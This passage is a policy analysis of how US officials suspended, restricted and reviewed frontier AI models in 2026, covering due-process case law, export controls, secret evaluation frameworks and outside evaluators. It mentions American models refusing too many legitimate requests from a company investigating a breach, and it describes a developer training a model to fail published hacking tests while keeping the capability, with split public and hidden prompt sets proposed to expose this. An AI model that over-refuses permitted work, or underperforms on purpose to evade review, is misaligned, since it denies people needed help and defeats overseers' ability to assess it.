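Suppose, using invented figures, that officials think there is a 20% chance that a jailbreak is serious. A suspension would cost $5 million a day and, if the jailbreak is serious, would prevent $50 million of damage a day. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million a day, which is more than the cost. At a 10% chance, the expected benefit would equal the cost.

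Now suppose the suspension will last 18 days unless a hearing ends it. The hearing takes three days, costs $1 million and always reaches the right answer. The table gives the expected net benefit of each policy, compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | 20% chance of real danger | 5% chance of real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend for 18 days without a hearing | $90 million | −$45 million |
| Suspend at once and finish a hearing in three days | $149 million | $25 million |
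| Hold the hearing first and suspend only if the danger is real | $134 million | $33 million |

At a 20% chance, suspending at once brings a net benefit of $5 million a day, or $15 million over the first three days. In the one case out of five where the hearing then confirms the danger, the suspension continues for another 15 days at a net benefit of $45 million a day, which adds an expected $135 million. Subtracting the cost of the hearing leaves $149 million. The hearing is valuable mainly because it ends an unnecessary suspension 15 days early in the other four cases.

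At a 5% chance, officials should hold the hearing first. But if they do suspend first, a quick hearing turns an expected loss of $45 million into an expected gain of $25 million. So a government that can promise a quick hearing has a stronger case for suspending first.

Real hearings sometimes reach the wrong result. If this one cleared one real danger in ten and confirmed one false alarm in ten, suspending first would still be worth about $130 million at a 20% chance. Officials would do better to skip the hearing and keep the suspension in place only if the hearing were right less than about 70% of the time.

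*H* is the hardest number to estimate because it includes only the harm that the suspension prevents. If attackers can get the same help from another model, *H* may be close to zero even when the jailbreak is real. An official can also justify almost any suspension by assuming a very large *H*. If *H* is $5 billion a day, for example, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%. A hearing should therefore let the developer challenge the estimate of harm as well as the claim that its safeguards failed.

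The model leaves out the possibility that an attacker does most of the damage on the first night, which would favour suspending sooner. It also assumes that officials must suspend the whole AI model. If they could block only its cybersecurity functions, *C* would be lower and they could act on weaker evidence.

### Ralls v. CFIUS and its limits

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small companies that were developing wind farms near restricted Navy airspace in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had made its case to the committee, but officials never showed the company the evidence against it.

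Two years later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that this violated due process. The government had to tell Ralls what action it planned, show the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a purchase, but the judges read that bar as not covering the procedure that led to the decision.

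The same court applied these requirements in August 2026 to a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on its list of "Chinese military companies". Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the court that the company had a protected interest because listing both harmed its reputation and barred it from some government contracts. The Pentagon therefore had to share its unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply before listing the company, even though the statute did not mention a hearing.

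The government argued that companies with advance notice might hide their foreign ties, for example by moving assets into new entities. Garcia replied that the government needed a "particularized" reason for delaying the hearing, not just a general appeal to national security. Hesai was publicly traded and had been on the list before, so it was unclear what it could have hidden if given notice. The opinion contrasts Hesai's situation with a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because its owner could have sailed it away.

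Anthropic could not have moved Fable 5 out of reach in the same way. Commerce would have acted in haste because attackers might use the jailbreak during the notice period. That reason is specific enough to satisfy the *Hesai* test if the evidence supports it, but it justifies only a short delay. Once the models were offline, the jailbreak could do no more harm, so officials no longer had that reason to withhold the evidence.

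*Ralls* has three important limits for a developer. First, it does not require the government to disclose classified evidence. Amazon's report seems to have been unclassified, since at least one outside security specialist saw a copy, but intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos 5 may well have been classified. Anthropic might therefore have received the evidence about the jailbreak but none about Chinese access, the concern that better supported restricting Mythos 5.

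The ruling also guarantees only a procedure, so officials may make the same decision again after hearing from the company. A court may leave the original decision in force while officials repeat the process. Hesai won its case but stayed on the Pentagon's list, because the court followed earlier security cases in which it had left such decisions in place. A developer that won in the same way might get documents and a chance to reply while its model stayed offline.

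### Why export orders are hard to challenge

Congress has made export decisions harder to challenge than most other government actions. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Commerce Department does not have to consult the public before making a rule, and the usual procedures for formal hearings do not apply. Companies also lose the ordinary right to ask a court to set aside an "arbitrary" decision, which they use to challenge most federal agencies.

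This exemption exists because export officials often act on secret intelligence or after confidential talks with allies, and because a slow public process could let a buyer obtain a weapon part before the restriction began. But the exemption also covers a decision to cut off a consumer product that hundreds of millions of people might use.

A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or that Commerce exceeded its powers, but the second argument is difficult to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Commerce's decision to put the textile company Changji Esquel on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour in China. Changji Esquel argued that the law did not allow a listing on human rights grounds. Because the usual form of court review was unavailable, the judges required the company to show an extreme and obvious error.

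This standard would matter a great deal in a case about hosted AI models. Commerce's claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export is doubtful, but it may not be an obvious error, so a court could think Commerce was probably wrong and still leave the order in force. A challenger might do better to argue that Commerce skipped the public process in section 4817, but that argument might not defeat the whole order, because Lutnick's letter also relied on a separate regulation.

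Judges also defer to officials' predictions about national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the government's view that teaching a terrorist group peaceful ways to resolve disputes could still help it commit violence. A judge would probably be just as reluctant to reject an official's prediction about how a hostile state might use a model. Judges are more confident about procedure, as *Ralls* and *Hesai* show. A developer's best claim against an export order may therefore be that officials failed to hear its side, although winning on that ground may only get the developer a hearing.

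### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers, the American startup Legion LegalTech, challenged the June order by suing the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion builds software for managing lawsuits. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company has developers working remotely from Canada, so the restriction on foreign persons directly affected its staff. Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and had made the model integral to its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

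Legion mainly claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and every other law that might support the order. It argued that no existing export category covered access to a model in the cloud. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion also invoked the exemption for "informational materials". Legion asked the court to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime (The Next Web, 2026).

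A customer faces an extra difficulty because the government did not address the order to it. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before officials ended the home's government funding, even though the residents might have to move. Legion would have a similar problem if it demanded a hearing. Its claim that Commerce lacked legal power suits its position better. Legion stressed in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and only obeyed the government. If a judge accepted that account, Commerce could not blame Anthropic for Legion's loss.

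Commerce and the White House did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Anthropic did not join the lawsuit and referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to report a government answer in court or a ruling.

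The government could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning no live dispute remains, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the government removed a man from its No Fly List and then argued that his lawsuit was moot. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for similar reasons. In June, Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. But Legion regained full access to Fable 5, and a judge might see little reason to rule on a control that no longer exists.

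If courts dismiss such cases as moot, Commerce could impose a series of short restrictions without having to defend one. A developer might also prefer negotiation to a lawsuit, as Anthropic did, because officials can restore its product faster than a court can. The legal limits on export orders may therefore stay untested even if Commerce issues such orders repeatedly.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

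Anthropic did sue over an earlier dispute, but that dispute was over its terms of use, not a capability concern. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude.

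The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that at 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring cases in two courts. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that one designation used 10 USC 3252, a military procurement law, while the other used 41 USC 4713, part of a broader 2018 law on supply-chain security. Challenges to designations under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation before Judge Rita Lin in California.

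Lin suspended the California designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it due process. Their only analysis was a four-page memorandum by the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government did not dispute this in court.

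Lin thought notice would have been very valuable because a quick exchange of letters could have cleared up Michael's mistake. She also saw no emergency, since the Pentagon decided when to install new versions. Officials didn't need to keep their evidence secret either, because they had filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

Anthropic lost the other case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design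 to prevent some military uses (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The two courts looked at different versions of Claude. Lin focused on the models the Pentagon had already installed, which Anthropic could not control, while Katsas focused on future ones. He accepted that the company shaped each new version through training, and reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using an old model forever. The two laws also define a supply-chain risk differently, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one.

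The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon's need to act quickly allowed it to exclude Anthropic first and hear from the company afterward, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, received a reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision. Katsas wrote that even if officials should have given notice earlier, the mistake was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and the Pentagon had rejected it.

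This reasoning is in tension with *Hesai*, in which different judges of the same court had refused, five weeks earlier, to assume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The cases can be distinguished because Hesai had no chance to answer the evidence before the Pentagon's decision became final, while Anthropic later got that chance. But Anthropic had to persuade an official who had already denounced it in public. If a failed appeal to the same official makes the lack of an earlier hearing harmless, officials have little reason to hold one first.

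Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law to cover deception and sabotage but not a supplier that openly enforced limits the government disliked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, again arguing that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal that decision too.

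These rulings apply only partly to capability concerns. The D.C. Circuit accepted a later hearing, which would help Commerce defend another sudden order. However, the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and governments have wide freedom in what they buy. Commerce restricted what Anthropic could sell to others, which is a stronger reason to require a hearing. Lin could also strike down the Pentagon's designation as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a judge could not strike down an export order on that ground.

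### Process under each form of response

An immediate order gives a developer the least time to respond but the clearest legal claim, because it directly takes something from the developer. Other forms of government response usually impose less, at least officially, so they give the developer fewer rights. The table compares the process a developer can expect under current American practice.

| Element | Immediate order | Informal request | Pre-release review | Published finding |
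|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | With the order or shortly before | With the request, usually before release | The developer starts the process | None required |
| Reasons | The legal basis, perhaps with few facts | Whatever officials choose to say | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Usually detailed and in writing |
| Evidence | Unclassified evidence, if a court applies *Ralls* | None owed | Some results, in confidence, but the coverage benchmark is secret | Results and general methods |
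| Chance to answer | Mostly after access stops | During negotiations | During testing, if officials allow it | Mostly after publication |
| Impartial decision | The official who imposed the order may also review it | None | No known independent decision-maker | Technical testers, though politicians may add their own claims |
| Appeal | Narrow review in court | Rarely possible without a final decision | No known procedure | Rarely possible, apart from a request for correction |

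A hearing is easiest to add to a pre-release review, because customers do not yet depend on the model and attackers cannot yet reach it. Officials can show the developer their results and let an independent expert hear both sides. An informal request made before release offers the same opportunity. OpenAI discussed GPT-5.6 with officials for weeks, but no independent person was responsible for settling disagreements.

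A published finding needs less process because it leaves the model on sale, but a short notice period would still let a developer point out mistakes in the testing.

Immediate orders are the government response most likely to have to take effect before the developer gets a hearing, so a fast hearing afterwards matters most for them. The Commerce Department could attach a summary of its unclassified evidence to an is-informed letter and appoint someone outside its export office to hear the developer within three days. If that person found the evidence too weak, the restriction would end unless the secretary gave new reasons in writing.

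## How much of the evidence should be public

A developer can answer the evidence against its model if officials show it a confidential summary. Its customers and competitors, and most members of Congress, would still be unable to judge whether officials were right. How much they should see depends on the kind of information, because a government that reviews or restricts a model has four different things it could publish:

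- The rules: which models officials review, how long they take, who decides, and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.
- The test methods: the tasks, the tools, the scoring, and the score at which a model counts as dangerous.
- The results: how a particular model performed.
- The reasons: why officials restricted that model or let its release go ahead.

A government can publish some of the evidence and withhold the rest. For example, CAISI's reports on Chinese models give results and general methods, while Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave a brief reason and no results.

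### The case for secrecy

A realistic cyber test is close to a real attack. To test whether a model can take over an industrial controller, testers need a controller with a real weakness, and a successful run leaves a record of how to exploit that weakness. Anyone who reads the full record can repeat the attack. Even a score alone may help a criminal choose between models.

Test details can also reveal what intelligence agencies know. If the NSA bases its tasks on techniques it has seen foreign hackers use, publishing the tasks would show the hackers which techniques it knows about. The reasons for a decision can be just as sensitive. If American officials learned from an informant that a Chinese group had access to Mythos 5, a detailed explanation might expose the informant. Even small facts can be sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service can combine them. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985),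 the Supreme Court accepted this argument when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on an old mind-control programme.

A company that submits an unreleased model to officials shows them what it will sell next and which customers want it first. If competitors could read this information, the company would have a good reason not to submit models voluntarily. Publishing the list of trusted partners would also show thieves where to find a model that officials consider too dangerous for general release.

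Finally, a developer that wants a high score on a published test can train its model on the tasks, which is why CAISI kept one of its programming tests private. If scores above a threshold trigger a review, a developer that wants to avoid one could instead train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving it able to carry out similar attacks.

| What officials could publish | Main reason for secrecy | Main reason for publication |
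|---|---|---|
| Rules | A developer might design a model to fall just outside them | Every company can learn whether and how to take part |
| Test methods | They can guide attackers, expose intelligence and help developers prepare | Outsiders can check what the test really measures |
| Results | They can point attackers to the most useful model or the weakest safeguards | Buyers and defenders can act, and other testers can find mistakes |
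| Reasons | They can expose an informant or a flaw that still works | People can compare one decision with the next |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for test methods and hardest for rules. An attacker learns nothing useful from a 30-day time limit or the name of the office that runs a review. The exact threshold is an exception, but officials can withhold that number and publish the rest of the rules.

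### The case for publication

Publication helps people find mistakes. Both of the scores CAISI gave GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark were public, so readers could see that they differed. The Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's control over installed models became clear only when both sides had to present their evidence in court. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle officials to punish their critics. Nobody can judge whether such a claim is empty without seeing at least some of the reasons for it.

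Published reasons also let people check whether officials treat similar models alike. In late June 2026, for example, officials let several times as many organisations use Mythos 5 as GPT-5.6. The models' test results may have justified the difference, but outsiders cannot check. In August, five U.S. senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how it would apply the same standard to developers with comparable models. They also asked how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make, including informal requests.

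Foreign governments need this information as well. A British or Japanese regulator that can read the American standard and the result may not have to repeat the whole test, but one that sees only that Washington has cleared a model has to take the decision on trust. The senators warned that customers and allies who cannot predict American restrictions may turn to Chinese models. They cited one Chinese lab's share price, which roughly doubled after the June order. The price rise is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the worry about reliability is reasonable after an order that cut off every foreign user in one evening.

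### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary review framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline but did not release the text. President Trump's June order had classified only the benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and the threshold for coverage, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Policymakers therefore expected to see the rest. A White House official said that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

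That remark confirms that officials had a choice, but doesn't explain their decision. The order did not require them to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes, so withholding it did not violate the order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

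The largest developers knew much more than everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies joined them at the White House briefing on 4 August. As Semafor pointed out that day, companies that were not at the briefing had to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose terms they could not read.

Developers of open models were especially uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some did not know whether they could submit a model at all. The reported exemption for open models spares their developers some work, but some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Publishing the text would settle whether developers of open models can take part, but it would not remove the commercial advantage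 of approval and might make that advantage more widely known.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to release the framework. They ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group usually associated with the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories argued that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules for frontier AI. In an earlier statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

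The nonprofit Protect Democracy tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records but exempts some categories. It filed its request on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) said the value of the records was "measured in weeks", partly because Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections for a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

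The government first produced 132 pages of records in mid-September. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it had found in response to a request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The main document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July and is only seven pages. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority. The other 46 pages are messages that told developers which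 trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

The government said it withheld the framework because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and legal privileges that protect internal advice and presidential communications. The security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless only parts of the document are classified. FOIA normally requires an agency to release whatever it can separate from the exempt material, but the government said it could not separate anything.

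Its other grounds for withholding a finished set of rules look weaker. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, which fits a report of a software flaw better than the government's own procedure. The privilege for internal advice covers discussion before a decision, and in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) the Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use it to hide the "working law" they apply. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington warned against governing by "secret law" and rejected a claim of presidential privilege over a foreign aid directive that the White House had circulated widely within government. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law because it binds nobody. Judges also usually defer to officials on classified passages. No court appears to have ruled on these claims about the framework.

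The index also suggests how officials handled the GPT-5.6 preview. The messages about trusted partners run from 25 June, the day before the preview, to 17 September. If the government's description is accurate, officials were clearing partners, which fits Sam Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval better than OpenAI's public statement that it had only shared names. The government withheld these messages partly because the names came from confidential customer lists. That is a good reason to withhold customers' names, but not the criteria officials used to approve them.

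The White House does not appear to have released the framework by early December. A lawsuit may eventually force its release, but records requests are too slow to help anyone judge a model under review. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that even simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for its request to be refused, nearly three times the length of a 30-day model review.

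The administration also restricted the publication of test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. CAISI still published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September, so the pause either ended quickly or did not apply to them. CAISI has not published its tests of Fable 5's safeguards or of GPT-5.6.

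### Public rules and secret tests

The simplest compromise is to publish the rules and keep the test questions secret. The US Federal Reserve has long used a version of this in its stress tests, which estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It publishes the hypothetical recession and each bank's result, but for years it withheld many details of its loss models, partly to stop banks from adjusting their holdings to suit the models. Banking groups sued over the secrecy in 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them. The banks had complained that they could not challenge the calculations without seeing them, and a developer whose model crosses a classified threshold would have the same problem.

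Testers can reduce this problem by publishing some of their questions and keeping the rest hidden. Suppose they split 200 jailbreak prompts at random and publish 100. A developer trains its filter on the published prompts and then blocks 99 of them, but only 60 of the hidden ones. The safeguards would have scored 99% on the public prompts alone, but the hidden prompts give a more realistic 60%. The 39-point gap is far too large to be chance, so it also shows that the developer prepared for the test. The same comparison would expose a model that fails the published hacking tasks but succeeds on similar hidden ones.

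This method still lets a developer see what kind of questions it will face and object to unsuitable ones. Testers would need to replace the public half regularly and should leave out any task that reveals an attack that still works. For tests based on intelligence, they could write imitation tasks of similar difficulty.

This compromise would require very little new work for the August 2026 framework. Officials could black out the threshold and any other classified passages, then release the rest of the seven pages. Small companies could then read the definitions, and foreign governments could find out whether they qualify as trusted partners.

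### Unclassified summaries and security-cleared reviewers

An unclassified summary can explain a decision without revealing its most sensitive evidence. The senators asked for this kind of answer in August, with a classified annex if necessary. But officials write the summary themselves and can make it too vague to check.

British law sets a minimum for what the government must disclose to the suspect in some security cases. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) concerned control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. The House of Lords held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the security-cleared lawyer who represents him in secret hearings. Officials can withhold the source of an allegation, but they cannot rely mainly on an allegation that the suspect has no means of answering.

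A similar standard would have required much more than Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence. A useful public summary could have stated how many testers had reproduced the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, whether they had tried the same tasks on rival models, and whether officials had separate evidence of foreign access. It could have done so without publishing the prompts or identifying an informant.

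If even a summary would reveal too much, security-cleared reviewers could examine the full evidence. They might rerun a classified benchmark to see whether it measures a real danger, or check whether intelligence about a foreign user supports the restriction. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. This would let the experts find faults in a test before officials use it to make decisions.

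But cleared reviewers cannot show the public why they reached their conclusions. They may also struggle to test a technical claim if they cannot discuss it with the developer's engineers. British security-cleared lawyers face a comparable problem, because they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent after seeing the secret evidence. The executive branch also controls who gets a clearance, so an administration could exclude a reviewer it found inconvenient. Using cleared reviewers makes the most sense for intelligence reports, whereas reviewing a jailbreak that ordinary researchers found in a commercial product does not require a clearance.

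### Delayed release

Some information is dangerous for only a few weeks. Officials could have published their evidence about the jailbreak in July, after Anthropic had blocked Amazon's method, with much less risk than on 12 June. Publishing it then would not have helped customers during the shutdown, but it would have let outside researchers judge whether the government had overreacted.

Delaying publication works less well when the danger lasts. The owner of an old water-pump controller may be unable to patch it for years, and nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open model. Intelligence sources may need protection for decades. Officials should therefore consider each part of the evidence separately, rather than withhold a whole file because one part must stay secret permanently.

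A delay also needs a deadline, or officials can postpone publication indefinitely. A workable rule might require them to publish their reasons 60 days after restricting a model. If they wanted to withhold a passage for longer, a named official would have to explain in writing what harm its release would cause and set a new date. The public would at least know that a passage had been withheld and when to ask for it again.

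### Outside evaluators who publish

Developers have also recently tried giving outsiders access to confidential material and letting them publish their own conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

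*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If an evaluator can refuse a delay, the request only gives OpenAI a chance to raise a concern, but if the evaluator can't refuse, a long delay could keep a critical report unpublished until customers have moved on to the next model.

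METR had already found ways to make redactions less of a problem for readers. Its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on catastrophic risk drew partly on confidential evidence from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. For that earlier review, METR had read five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where a conclusion depends on evidence the public cannot see. METR also expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line with the review, and promised to publish another review if the revisions changed its opinion (METR (2026)).

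METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know the companies have not hidden a fact that METR thinks would change the result.

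Under these arrangements, companies choose which evaluators to admit and agree to the terms voluntarily, so an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may soften its criticism. Publishing the full agreements would help outsiders see what each evaluator was allowed to examine and say.

The agreements also cover only what the companies know. METR could examine how easily a user can get past Fable 5's safeguards, but it could not tell the public whether American intelligence supported the claim that a Chinese group had used Mythos 5. The government could give evaluators access to its own testing on similar terms. Officials could remove a working attack or a source's name, but they could not block the report. The evaluator would state whether anything they removed had affected its conclusions.

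## Who should decide, and on what authority

Publishing the evidence would let outsiders check whether officials made a sound decision about a model, but not whether those officials were the right people to make it. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, decided that no foreigner could use it without a licence. A claim to make such decisions can rest on five things:

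- Legal authority: a law gives the decision-maker the power it uses.
- Equal treatment: developers with comparable models face comparable restrictions.
- Competence: the decision-maker has the knowledge and staff to judge the risk.
- Independence: the decision-maker has no commercial or political stake in the outcome.
- Public consent: voters can influence the decision, usually through the people they elect.

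Anthropic knew Fable 5 better than anyone but stood to make money from its release. Lutnick answered to an elected president, but his legal authority was doubtful and he depended on others for technical advice.

### The case for leaving release to developers

An AI company's engineers can see how people use a model, spot a new jailbreak in their logs and change a filter without waiting for a government decision. Reddie accepts that companies may have expertise that governments lack, especially in a field that changes this quickly.

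BIS, the bureau that enforced the June order, relies on CAISI to test models and may be struggling with its ordinary work. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July cites a trade publication's report, based on unnamed sources, of dysfunction and low morale at BIS. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Both reports are reasons to doubt that the bureau could supervise every major release, though neither shows that Lutnick misjudged Fable 5.

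Officials also have few ways to enforce a control on a hosted model. The R Street Institute points out that inspectors can track a controlled machine by its serial number and visit the site where its buyer uses it. But someone who uses a hosted model may have given only an email address and a few details on a form, and can hide their location. An American customer can also forward the model's answers abroad. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt. It recommends concentrating on the points where people use models, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring systems. Developers and their cloud providers already run most of these.

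The most ambitious argument is that government controls cannot stop capabilities from spreading. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic, with downloadable weights, and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on a Chinese one, and a Japanese company promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. They treat all three as responses to American policy. That may be true of the marketing, but training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2.

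They also cite the controls on advanced chips. After three years of tightening restrictions, Chinese models had moved closer to the frontier. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. So the controls did not keep Chinese developers out of the market, but these figures don't measure how far ahead American models would be without the controls. OpenRouter's customers may also choose a model more for its price than its abilities.

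Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the June order locked out most of the American laboratories' own engineers, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because the order did not cover citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

If attackers can download a capable model, holding back an American one may mainly hurt defenders. Five Democratic senators give an example in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model, because American models refused too many of its requests. But those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, so letting developers decide what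 to release would not have prevented them. The senators do suspect, however, that fear of government action makes developers more cautious than they need to be.

The argument about spread is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay, because open models still trail the best closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, which gives defenders time to patch. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose export controls on deployed models but favour regulation at home. They point out that China requires a security assessment and an official filing before a company offers a model to the public. More than 700 models had completed that filing by the end of 2025. China also uses the process to control political content, which makes it a poor model for a democracy, but the process did not stop Chinese developers from catching up.

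### Why developers should not decide alone

A developer keeps most of the profit from releasing a model, while other people bear most of the damage if it goes wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $200 million and be worth another $100 million to customers, but there is a 1% chance that attackers will use it to cause $50 billion of damage, mostly to hospitals, utilities and others who never bought it. The expected damage is $500 million, which exceeds the total benefit of $300 million. But if the developer expects lawsuits to make it pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected cost is $50 million, so it still expects to gain $150 million by releasing early.

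Stronger liability could narrow this gap without giving officials power over releases. But victims would have to prove which model the attackers used, and even a very large company might be unable to pay for a $50 billion disaster.

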